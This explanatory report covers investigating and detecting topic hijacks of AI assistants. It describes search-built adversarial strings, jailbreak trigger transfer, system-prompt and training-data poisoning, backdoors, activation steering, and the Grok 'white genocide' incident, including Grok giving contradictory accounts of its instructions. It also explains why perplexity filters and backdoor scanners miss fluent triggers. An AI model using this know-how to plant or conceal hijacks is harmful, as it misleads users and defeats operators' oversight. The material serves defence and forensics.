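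The program made one string for each of four open models, without access to test questions, correct answers or scores. Wu and colleagues then ran nine standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and fell in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs.

To see what had gone wrong, three people reviewed 250 failures from each model on questions where it had scored better without the string.

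| Model | Average change in score | Main types of failure reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −66.5 points | Short, collapsed answers (88.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −45.9 points | Badly formatted answers (62.8%), short collapse (36.4%) |
| Mistral-7B | −27.9 points | Off-task over-generation (96.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.5 points | Wrong but well-formed answers (61.2%) |

In the Mistral row, the search rewarded only the suppression of a normal opening, yet 242 of the 250 failures reviewed were long off-task answers. An attack on usefulness can therefore cause off-task output even if the attacker never chose a topic. An investigator who looks only for a recurring subject, such as lighthouses, could miss this kind of attack. Even when the output does have a strange subject, it may not be the attacker's message.

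The 96.8% is a share of Mistral's reviewed failures, so most of its answers may still have been on task. The label also doesn't show that the extra text kept to one subject. In Gemma's row, some answers may be marked wrong because the benchmark's software couldn't find the final choice, though a customer reading them might be satisfied.

Failures from the same string tended to resemble one another. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure with five other proposal models, which gave 24 strings in all, and grouped the failed answers by meaning. For 19 of the strings, at least 70% of the failures fell into a single group. So when several customers ask unrelated questions and get oddly similar bad answers, there is reason to search their inputs for a shared string.

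Blocking that string may not be enough, because all of the 20 highest-ranked strings for each model reduced its average score. The loss varied with the proposal model, from 1.1 points to 66.5. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20.5 points with the default proposal model and 34.2 with a larger one, so a weak result may only mean that the search missed the best strings.

For comparison, handwritten distractions lowered scores by 12.1 points, even though the researchers picked the most damaging one for each model and benchmark. Strings from GCG, a search method designed for jailbreaks, lowered them by 24.3 points, so a string built for a jailbreak can also spoil answers to harmless questions. These results don't show which search method is better, because each kept its original goal.

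The four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The attacker also needs next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Wu and colleagues didn't establish how suppressing the first token leads to the later failure. The score finds harmful strings, but some other effect of those strings inside the model may cause the damage.

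### Whether a trigger works on another model

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial model might build a trigger on an open model and hope it works on both. Triggers carried over fairly well between classifiers in 2019 tests by Wallace and colleagues. One classifier left out of the search for triggers lost even more accuracy than those used in it. The trigger words matched quirks in the training data, which all the classifiers shared.

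Triggers for chat models carry over less reliably. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether jailbreak strings built on some open models would work on others, using 13 models in all. Results were inconsistent even within a model family. Strings built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. The researchers reproduced an earlier finding that some strings worked on GPT-3.5, but saw little effect on GPT-4.

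Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 jailbreak strings for each of four open models. Strings built for Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Some strings failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. How similar two requests were in meaning barely predicted whether a string built for one would work on the other, so an investigator shouldn't expect the affected questions to share a subject.

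These results come from jailbreaks, which have to overcome a model's training to refuse. Ball and colleagues found that the strings that transferred best to other models were those that pushed the model's internal state furthest from refusal. A string that only has to spoil an answer doesn't need that push, and might transfer either more easily or less easily. EndoUT doesn't show which, because Wu and colleagues built a separate string for each model and didn't try one model's string on another.

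The evidence of weak transfer is stronger for images. Bailey and colleagues' images had a 0% success rate when moved between LLaVA and another model, BLIP-2. An image tuned on two models worked on both (with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%) but never on a third. In a much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were tuned on but almost never jailbroke any other, even one with the same image-reading component or language model.

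The exceptions were near-identical models. A picture tuned on one model partly worked on versions trained with some additional data, but it lost most of its effect as the original model's training continued. When the researchers instead tuned a picture on eight close relatives of a target, it worked nearly as well as possible on most targets they tried.

An operator who runs a popular open model unchanged is the easiest target, because an attacker can download an exact copy and test the trigger on it as often as needed. Training the model further might break an existing trigger, but an attacker with several similar versions of the model could build one that is more likely to survive such training.

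### Looking for improbable text

Scrambled strings are unlike anything people normally write, so they have high perplexity under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, and *TopicAttack* measured it for injected instructions. A filter calculates the perplexity of each input and flags high values. This works well against nonsense triggers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter caught between 86% and 100% of them on Llama-3-8B, depending on the test.

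But a long message can hide a short string. In an invented example, a 100-token message with an average surprise of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. If ten of those tokens are nonsense with a surprise of 10 each, the average rises to 3.7 and the perplexity to about 40, which a message full of product codes could also reach. If only one token is nonsense, the perplexity stays under 22. A filter that scores ten tokens at a time would give the ten nonsense tokens a perplexity of about 22,000.

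In *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications*, Levi and Neumann (2024) started with a handwritten override that made Llama 2 print a set phrase in 10 of 35 test applications. Adding words found by search, often just one harmless word, raised this to 20, or to 17 when a different, older model guided the search. A perplexity filter would have trouble detecting one stray word, but a reader would still see the override around it.

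Attackers can also make the whole trigger fluent by adding a term to the search that penalises surprising text. This lowers the same quantity that the filter measures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used natural-sounding triggers against classifiers. *GhostPrompt* (2026) includes a coherence term in its search for one prompt that steers a model to the attacker's output across many images.

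In tests, perplexity filters have missed fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluently worded attacks at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. On a set of financial texts, Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 11.4 for documents planted by DEJA, the attack that makes an assistant hedge, and 20.1 for clean ones, so a stricter filter would have removed clean documents first. Clumsy text can also pass if it is repeated. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found averages of 154.1 for planted documents and 46.6 for clean ones, but repeating the planted text within the document lowered its perplexity to the normal range.

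A better test looks for a lasting change partway through the text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, track the model's uncertainty about the next token, its entropy, as it reads a message. They subtract the typical entropy of the system prompt and divide by its typical spread, which gives a value Z_t for each token. Then they keep a running total,

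W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t),

and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. If Z_t swings between +1 and −1, the total keeps returning to about 0. If it stays at 0.8 for 20 tokens, the total reaches 16, although no single token stands out.

They tested this on 1,012 jailbreak requests with search-built endings and 1,012 harmless messages chosen to have similar perplexities, so perplexity over the whole message was no better than guessing. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Across six models, the best short-window perplexity test scored 0.74 to 0.83 and the running total scored 0.77 to 0.85. On Llama-2-7B, the running total scored 0.87 when it used ordinary surprise and 0.82 when it used entropy. Some fluent triggers therefore leave a trace in the probabilities, but averaging over the whole message hides it.

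In a test where half of all messages were attacks, about a fifth of the messages flagged on Llama-2-7B were harmless. The method also needs token probabilities. The researchers tested it only on strings at the end of a user's message and left web pages and retrieved documents for later work.

The easiest useful check for an operator is to measure how improbable each part of the context is, separately and in short windows, and compare the results with normal text from the same source. The source matters because computer code, rare languages and reference numbers are all improbable compared with ordinary prose. Staff should then read whatever stands out. The strings built by Geiping and colleagues often contained fragments of code, words from several languages and unclosed brackets. The model's reply sometimes closed these brackets before returning to normal, so a stray closing bracket near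 the start of an answer is weak evidence of such a string.

An operator who hosts the model can also use EndoUT's score to measure how far a suspect passage lowers the probability of the usual first token. Wu and colleagues didn't test it as a detector, and useful documents also change how an answer begins, so a high score would only justify a closer look.

These text tests don't apply to images. If the failing conversations contain an image, staff should save the original file, since a screenshot or resized copy may lose the small pixel changes that matter. They can then ask the same questions in new conversations, with and without the image. An image that makes the model give the same reply to several unrelated questions is suspicious, even if it looks ordinary.

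## Checking the system prompt, the training data and the model's internals

A planted page, memory or image affects only the conversations that contain it. When an assistant goes off topic for all its users within the same hour, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the system prompt, the model or the software that runs it. But a shared cause doesn't always affect every user. If a developer unknowingly ships a model with a trigger trained into it, only the few customers whose messages contain the trigger will see anything wrong.

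### The Grok incident

The clearest public case is the one in which Grok kept telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. It took about a week in May 2025:

- 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time: someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The time comes from xAI's later statement.
- 14 May, during the day: users noticed the strange replies. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Aric Toler of *The New York Times* documented them first, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed the pattern. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them.
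- 15 May: Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Late that evening xAI published an explanation, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes.
- 21 May: The Decoder reported that Grok was answering questions about both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

It isn't clear how long the fault lasted. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes "a few hours" of it, but also an entire afternoon. Even on the US East Coast, the afternoon began nearly six hours after the change, so either the fault began late or it ran for hours before many people noticed.

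Grok brought up violence against white farmers in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. When a baseball podcast asked for Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure for his season, then discussed attacks on white farmers and the song "Kill the Boer". Another user wanted to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. A picture of a dog drew a long reply about the killing of farmers. When users objected that an answer was off topic, Grok often apologised in its next reply and then returned to South Africa. This is consistent with a cause in the system prompt, which is part of the model's input for every reply, whereas a user's complaint is just one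 more message.

The Henderson reply was a partial hijack because it included the statistics. The reply about the dog seems closer to a full hijack. The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) describes the general pattern as real answers with long rants added.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said it had reversed the change, and it promised three remedies:

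- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on changes.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. A review process already existed, but whoever made this change had got round it.
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The statement does not name the person responsible, give a motive or reproduce the altered text. It also leaves open whether that person wanted the subject to come up in unrelated conversations. An instruction about how to answer one political question could have affected other conversations by accident, so the incident only partly meets the condition of intent. By 19 May xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust replies had the same cause. The repair may also have been incomplete, since The Register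 reported that some users could apparently still trigger the old behaviour with a slang phrase.

Of the remedies, publishing the prompts helps outsiders most, because they can now compare versions. But a published prompt shows only one way of controlling a model. In February 2025, xAI removed an earlier unauthorised instruction that had stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer afterwards, which The Decoder takes as a sign that xAI may also have been using other methods, such as further training.

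Before xAI's statement, 404 Media asked two researchers what might have caused the behavior. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected the system prompt, which matches xAI's later account. He suspected it partly because he thought a subtler change to the model's weights, its learned parameters, would affect only relevant questions. That argument is weak, because the goblins in OpenAI's models came from training and also appeared in unrelated conversations. His better argument was that altering the weights would have taken much longer, and this change had clearly been released in a hurry. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but he thought that clumsy further training or a deliberate change to the model's internals could have caused the behavior.

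### What an assistant can tell you about its own prompt

Grok wrote in several replies that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered that it was not. An investigator who saw only one of these replies could have reached either conclusion, depending on which reply it was.

A model's account of its instructions has some value, because the system prompt is in its context and the model may copy it word for word. But it can just as easily produce a plausible explanation instead, particularly when the question suggests one. Once the operator replaces the prompt, the model has no record of the old one unless it appears elsewhere in the context.

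The Holocaust replies show how easily such an account can mislead. The researcher Zeynep Tufekci shared what Grok presented as its temporary prompt. The Decoder suggested that a reported instruction to doubt mainstream narratives might have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. But the prompts that xAI later published as Grok's normal ones also told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. The normal prompt could therefore have produced the replies as easily as the temporary one.

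It is better to read the system prompt file directly, but staff who can't see it can still get a lead by asking the model for its instructions in several new conversations, without mentioning the stray subject. A sentence that comes back word for word each time is more likely to be in the prompt than one that changes with the phrasing of the question.

### Poisoning the system prompt

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied what an attacker can do by altering the standing instructions. They write f(s, x) for the model's answer to request x under system prompt s, and count a changed prompt s* as poisoned if

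f(s*, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in some non-empty set X.

This formula covers much more than topic hijacks. One request whose answer changes only in wording is enough to satisfy it, so it would also cover a harmless edit by the developer. The attacker's intention has to be established separately.

They tried three kinds of change on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding flaws in code, judging logical statements and comparing decimals.

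The most damaging method was a plain instruction. When a model was told that all assertions were true, it answered "True" to every assertion. When told that the code it would see had no vulnerabilities, it missed ones it had found before. Guo and Cai rated this method highly effective for every task and model but did not report a success rate. The "True" case nearly fits the formula for a topic hijack because the answer no longer depends on the request, although the model is still doing the right kind of task.

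Wrong examples had a narrower effect. When a prompt's examples scored sunny days and Fridays as sad, the model gave similar sentences lower scores. The error spread further when the model could see earlier turns. If the attacker followed up with a message about getting chocolate on a Friday, a later user's sentence about chocolate could also get a low score.

The third method is the hardest to notice in a review. Its examples reach the right answers by faulty reasoning, for instance that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The same reasoning wrongly makes 7.18 greater than 7.8. The method worked well on models that answer directly, less well on large reasoning models and poorly on a small one. Asking the model to think step by step did not help. Users could prevent the decimal error only by spelling out the correct steps. Code checking remained badly affected even with hints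 about likely flaws.

These ratings measure lost accuracy on older models, and none of the changes introduced a new subject. But an order to discuss lighthouses is about as simple as an order to answer "True", and a changed prompt can make a model bring up one subject in unrelated conversations, as happened with Grok. Better resistance to prompt injection might not help much, because vendors train models to trust the system prompt more than a web page, and here the attacker's text is in the system prompt.

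To plant a malicious system prompt, an attacker has to break into the application, exploit a flaw in one of its software libraries, intercept its traffic with the model, or distribute a ready-made application that contains the prompt. Two of these routes leave the developer's own copy of the prompt unchanged, so checking that copy may not reveal the attack.

### Poisoned training data

Developers first train a language model to predict text from enormous collections, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then turn the model into an assistant. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data.

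Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much text an attacker would need. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built each poisoned document from three pieces:

1. the opening of an ordinary document, cut at a random length of up to 1,000 characters;
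2. a trigger phrase;
3. between 400 and 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary, which read as gibberish.

A model trained on such documents should learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website to make a poisoned model useless whenever it retrieves a page from that site.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice as much clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

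Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. Gibberish was measured by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the continuations, since perplexity is high for random tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

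Before this study, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. As developers train larger models on more text, an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents has more places to put them without having to do more work.

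It is cheaper to attack a model when it is being trained further. In an early example, described in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained a very long repetition. This cost less than a dollar. When asked to repeat something, the model then wrote until it hit its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of 489 after training on clean examples. Its answers to ordinary questions were as good as before. This was an exhaustion attack, and the user still had to ask for a repetition to trigger it.

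### Whether 250 documents could change the subject

The perplexity test would miss the lighthouse assistant, because a fluent paragraph about lighthouses is easy to predict. The 250-document result is therefore direct evidence only about gibberish output.

A second experiment by Souly and colleagues comes closer to a topic hijack. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on poisoned data, so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Similar triggers didn't switch the language. The experiment shows that poisoned pretraining can install fluent behaviour, but it isn't a topic hijack, because a model that explains overdraft fees in German has still answered the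 question.

A behaviour planted in pretraining may also not survive into the finished product. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. The researchers did not test whether either backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) would survive post-training.

Two papers from 2026 did test whether planted behaviour survives later training, and they disagree about large models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a fixed action in three models and then turned them into assistants with clean post-training. With a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, the models took the action at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Tests of ability on clean requests did not reveal the backdoor.

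Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used fluent text with no trigger to plant a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is more like a subject. They measured which company's name the model gave a higher probability in a matching sentence. Here post-training removed more of the effect from the larger models, leaving about 40% of it at 65 million parameters but under 15% at 709 million.

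The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Hu and colleagues planted a memorised response tied to a trigger. Clean post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so they never contradict that response. Ordinary training examples may work directly against a planted preference that has no trigger. If that is the reason, a hijack that needs a trigger would last longer than one that makes a model talk about lighthouses all the time. A developer would also notice the second kind much more easily before release.

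The amount of poison also matters. For their main results, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, which is over 200 times as many tokens as the 250 gibberish documents contained. When they used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter assistant showed the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. So 250 documents may be enough to poison a model in pretraining but far too few to affect the assistant that people eventually use. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker can plant behaviour as durably when it goes beyond a memorised string, as a topic hijack with varied paragraphs would.

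Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily text gets into the training data. They imagined an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated this on archived pages instead of posting anything. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments inserted there, 71.9% survived the step that turns a page into plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying the three gives

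0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have somewhere to comment. A program could do that. The estimate is rough, though, since the simulated comments averaged under 40 words and Souly and colleagues' documents were far longer.

Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. Fluent poison may therefore be harder to remove than the gibberish used in the 250-document study.

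These experiments make it plausible that someone could train a triggered topic hijack into a model through public text, but none of them made an assistant change the subject. Nobody can yet say how many documents such a hijack would take.

### Golden Gate Claude

Someone with access to a running model can make it bring up one subject in any conversation without changing the prompt or the training data. Anthropic demonstrated this in May 2024 with a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

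A model's activations are the vectors it uses to represent tokens as it works. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found millions of directions in these vectors that seemed to correspond to concepts. They called these directions features. One feature was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains how to use such a feature to change a model's behaviour. If h is the activation vector and v is the feature's direction, the software replaces h with

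h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The vector h changes with the request, but αv is always the same. With a small α the request still largely determines the answer. As α grows, the constant part takes over and the bridge turns up in more and more answers. For the demonstration Anthropic held the feature at ten times its activation, according to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*.

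When asked how to spend ten dollars, Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Most of these replies loosely address the request, so the effect resembles a partial hijack. The model was online for 24 hours and was not an attack, since Anthropic announced it and users chose it by clicking a picture of the bridge.

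Strong steering does other damage too. Anthropic later tested 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely fell between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, where some settings made the model unusable. Even moderate steering had side effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's choices on immigration questions by 21.6%, more than the feature that was supposed to be about immigration did.

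These side effects make it hard to work backwards from a strange answer to a particular feature. The feature labels are also uncertain. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a typical text in which the bridge feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only at very high activation. An investigator who finds an unusually active feature labelled "lighthouses" should treat that only as a hint.

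An insider could steer a model in this way, and so could an intruder on a server where an operator runs an open model, but a stranger who can only chat with the model can't. The added vector may be in the software that runs the model instead of in the weights file, which would then match the official copy exactly. To rule out steering, the operator has to run the same weights on a clean installation.

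### An order for the inspection

It makes sense to start with the system prompt, because anyone can change it in seconds and comparing two versions takes minutes. Staff should capture the full text the model received, including anything added by libraries or other services, and compare it line by line with the last version known to work. They should check examples as closely as instructions, including the reasoning in each example as well as the answer. A record of who changed what will narrow the search, though somebody may have bypassed the normal process, as happened in the Grok incident.

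A suspicious line is only a suspect until a test shows that it matters. Staff can send the same ordinary questions under the old and the new prompt, from a fresh account with no saved memories or retrieved documents. Next comes the model. If the vendor still offers the previous version, they should repeat both tests on it. An operator who has trained a model further can use the original as the earlier version. The four combinations separate most causes:

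| Where the fault appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| With the current prompt, on both models | An edit to the prompt |
| With the current model, under both prompts | A change to the model or to the software that runs it |
| Only with the current prompt and current model together | The new model responds badly to a new line in the prompt |
| In all four combinations | A flaw that both versions of the prompt or the model share |
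| In none | A trigger, memory or document missing from the test, or a fault that has ended |

If all four combinations fail, a fifth test on another developer's model is worthwhile. The earlier model may have learned from the same poisoned text, and a model trained further on an operator's own data can inherit a trigger from the original. Operators who run their own models should also compare the weights with the publisher's official copy and try the clean installation.

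Searching for a trained-in trigger comes last, because it takes the most work and can fail even when a trigger exists. Staff who have a failing message can look for text it shares with other failing conversations, then delete parts of it to see when the fault disappears. The results can be confusing, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to cause the fault. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the trained-in behaviour in one small model about half the time, so both halves of a message might cause the fault on their own.

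Without a failing message, the search needs the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for this purpose. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes training examples, trigger and all.
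2. Collect the fragments that recur in this output.
3. Put each fragment x in front of a few simple questions p and compute a score.
4. Take the ten fragments with the lowest scores, put each in front of 24 other questions, and check whether the answers have changed in the expected way.

The score is an average over the questions in step 3,

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ],

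with weights γ, δ and ζ. The first term is low when the tokens of the question pay little attention to the fragment, as if the model handled the two separately. The second is low when the output becomes very predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to print a fixed sentence after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 20%.

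A topic hijack would be harder to detect. For fixed outputs, step 4 looks for answers that have become nearly identical, and a model that writes a different paragraph about lighthouses each time might not reach the threshold. The researchers say other scores are possible, so someone could replace this one with a measure of shared subject. They tested only behaviour installed by further training, and mainly triggers with fixed wording.

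Other tools are at an earlier stage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases similar to a trigger. On a model that responded to a deployment marker, the method's top group of suggestions was about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test that examines a model's weights without running it. The test identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two small models, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it. A clean result from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

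Searching for the unwanted subject inside a model may also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was separate from the model's normal representation of language, so a search for signs of French there would have missed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), on similar triggers, adds that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Switching off a feature that activates on the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

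Customers of a closed service can't do any of this because they don't have the weights. They can send the vendor the failing messages, the exact prompt and the results of the four tests. While they wait, they can run the same messages on another developer's model.

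## Detecting a hijack by comparing outputs

The searches described so far each examine a possible source of the hijack, such as a web page, a saved memory, a line in the system prompt or a model's weights. Staff can also look for a hijack before they suspect a particular source, by running the assistant several times and comparing the answers. There are two kinds of these output-consistency checks, one that treats agreement between the answers as the warning sign and one that looks for disagreement.

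In the alteration test, staff make small changes to one input, such as adding a comma or substituting a synonym, and run each version. An ordinary question gets much the same answer every time. Many attacks depend on exact wording or pixel values, so some versions produce the attacker's output and others produce a normal answer. If the answers differ too much, the input may be an attack.

In the swap test, staff change the request x, keep the rest of the context c* fixed, and see whether the answer y changes. Answers that are too alike are a warning sign. The test follows directly from the definition of a topic hijack, P(y | x, c*) ≈ Q(y), in which y barely depends on x.

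### Five requests to four assistants

Suppose that the bank's staff send the same five requests to four versions of the assistant:

- a healthy one;
- one whose context always includes a help page with a scrambled string, built by search, that makes the model write about lighthouses;
- one whose system prompt contains a plain English order to discuss lighthouses;
- one with a damaged model that prints new random characters each time.

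The alteration test consists of changing a few characters throughout the context, running each request again, and scoring how similar the new answer is to the old one. A score of 1 means the two answers have the same meaning, and 0 means they have nothing in common. All these scores are invented.

| Request | Healthy | Scrambled string | System prompt order | Random gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
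| Overdraft fee | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Stolen card | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Mortgage rate | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Standing order | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Opening hours | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If an average below 0.70 raises the alarm, the alteration test catches the scrambled string and the gibberish, but it misses the order in the system prompt, whose average is almost the same as the healthy assistant's. A misplaced comma doesn't stop a model from following a plain instruction, so the assistant talks about lighthouses about as steadily as a healthy one talks about banking.

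For the swap test, the staff go back to the unaltered context and compare the answers to different requests. Each score below is the average similarity between one answer and the other four.

| Request | Healthy | Scrambled string | System prompt order | Random gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fee | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Stolen card | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mortgage rate | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
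| Standing order | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Opening hours | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

With an alarm above 0.60, the swap test catches both lighthouse assistants. It misses the gibberish, because random strings of characters have little in common. The gibberish has a much lower average similarity than the healthy assistant's answers, since real answers from a bank share some vocabulary and tone. The test therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The result also depends on how the software measures similarity, because some embedding models might place all nonsense close together. A model that repeats the same nonsense would score near 1.

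In the scrambled string's column, the stolen card scored 0.90 in the alteration test because the changes happened to miss the string, so one altered copy is not enough. Running the unaltered input twice first also helps. If those two answers disagree, as they would with the gibberish, the alterations can't be the reason.

### JailGuard and the alteration test

JailGuard, built by Zhang and colleagues, is a detailed version of the alteration test. It handles each input like this:

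1. Make eight altered copies and get the model's answer to each.
2. Turn the answers into vectors and calculate the cosine similarity S_ij of every pair.
3. Divide each row of the resulting table by its sum. Row i becomes a list of shares, Q_i, that describes how closely answer i resembles each of the eight.
4. Compare every pair of rows by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

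D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · log [ Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) ].

5. Flag the input if any D_ij reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images.

Suppose that the first two of three answers have a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.3 with both. The first answer's row of similarities is (1, 0.95, 0.3), which becomes (0.44, 0.42, 0.13) when divided by its sum. The third answer's row becomes (0.19, 0.19, 0.63). The divergence of the first row from the third is 0.52, far above the threshold. If the third answer had a similarity of 0.9 with the others, the divergence would be only 0.004. So a single odd answer is enough to raise the alarm, even if the attack survives in all the other copies. For the spam filter that passed a lottery scam, the divergence was 1.12.

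JailGuard also flags an input if all eight answers contain refusal phrases, because an attack that fails in every copy can produce eight matching refusals. This rule would also flag a harmless question that the assistant always refuses.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 ways of altering an input, which they call mutators:

| What changes | Mutators |
|---|---|
| Characters | Replace, insert or delete characters at random; add punctuation |
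| Words | Swap words for synonyms |
| The whole text | Translate it into a random language and back |
| Characters in key sentences | Replace or insert characters, five times as often in the three sentences with the most frequently used words |
| Image geometry | Flip horizontally; flip vertically; rotate; crop and resize |
| One region of an image | Cover a random spot with a small black mask |
| Colour and detail in an image | Invert bright pixels; convert to grey; blur; shift brightness and hue; reduce the number of colours |

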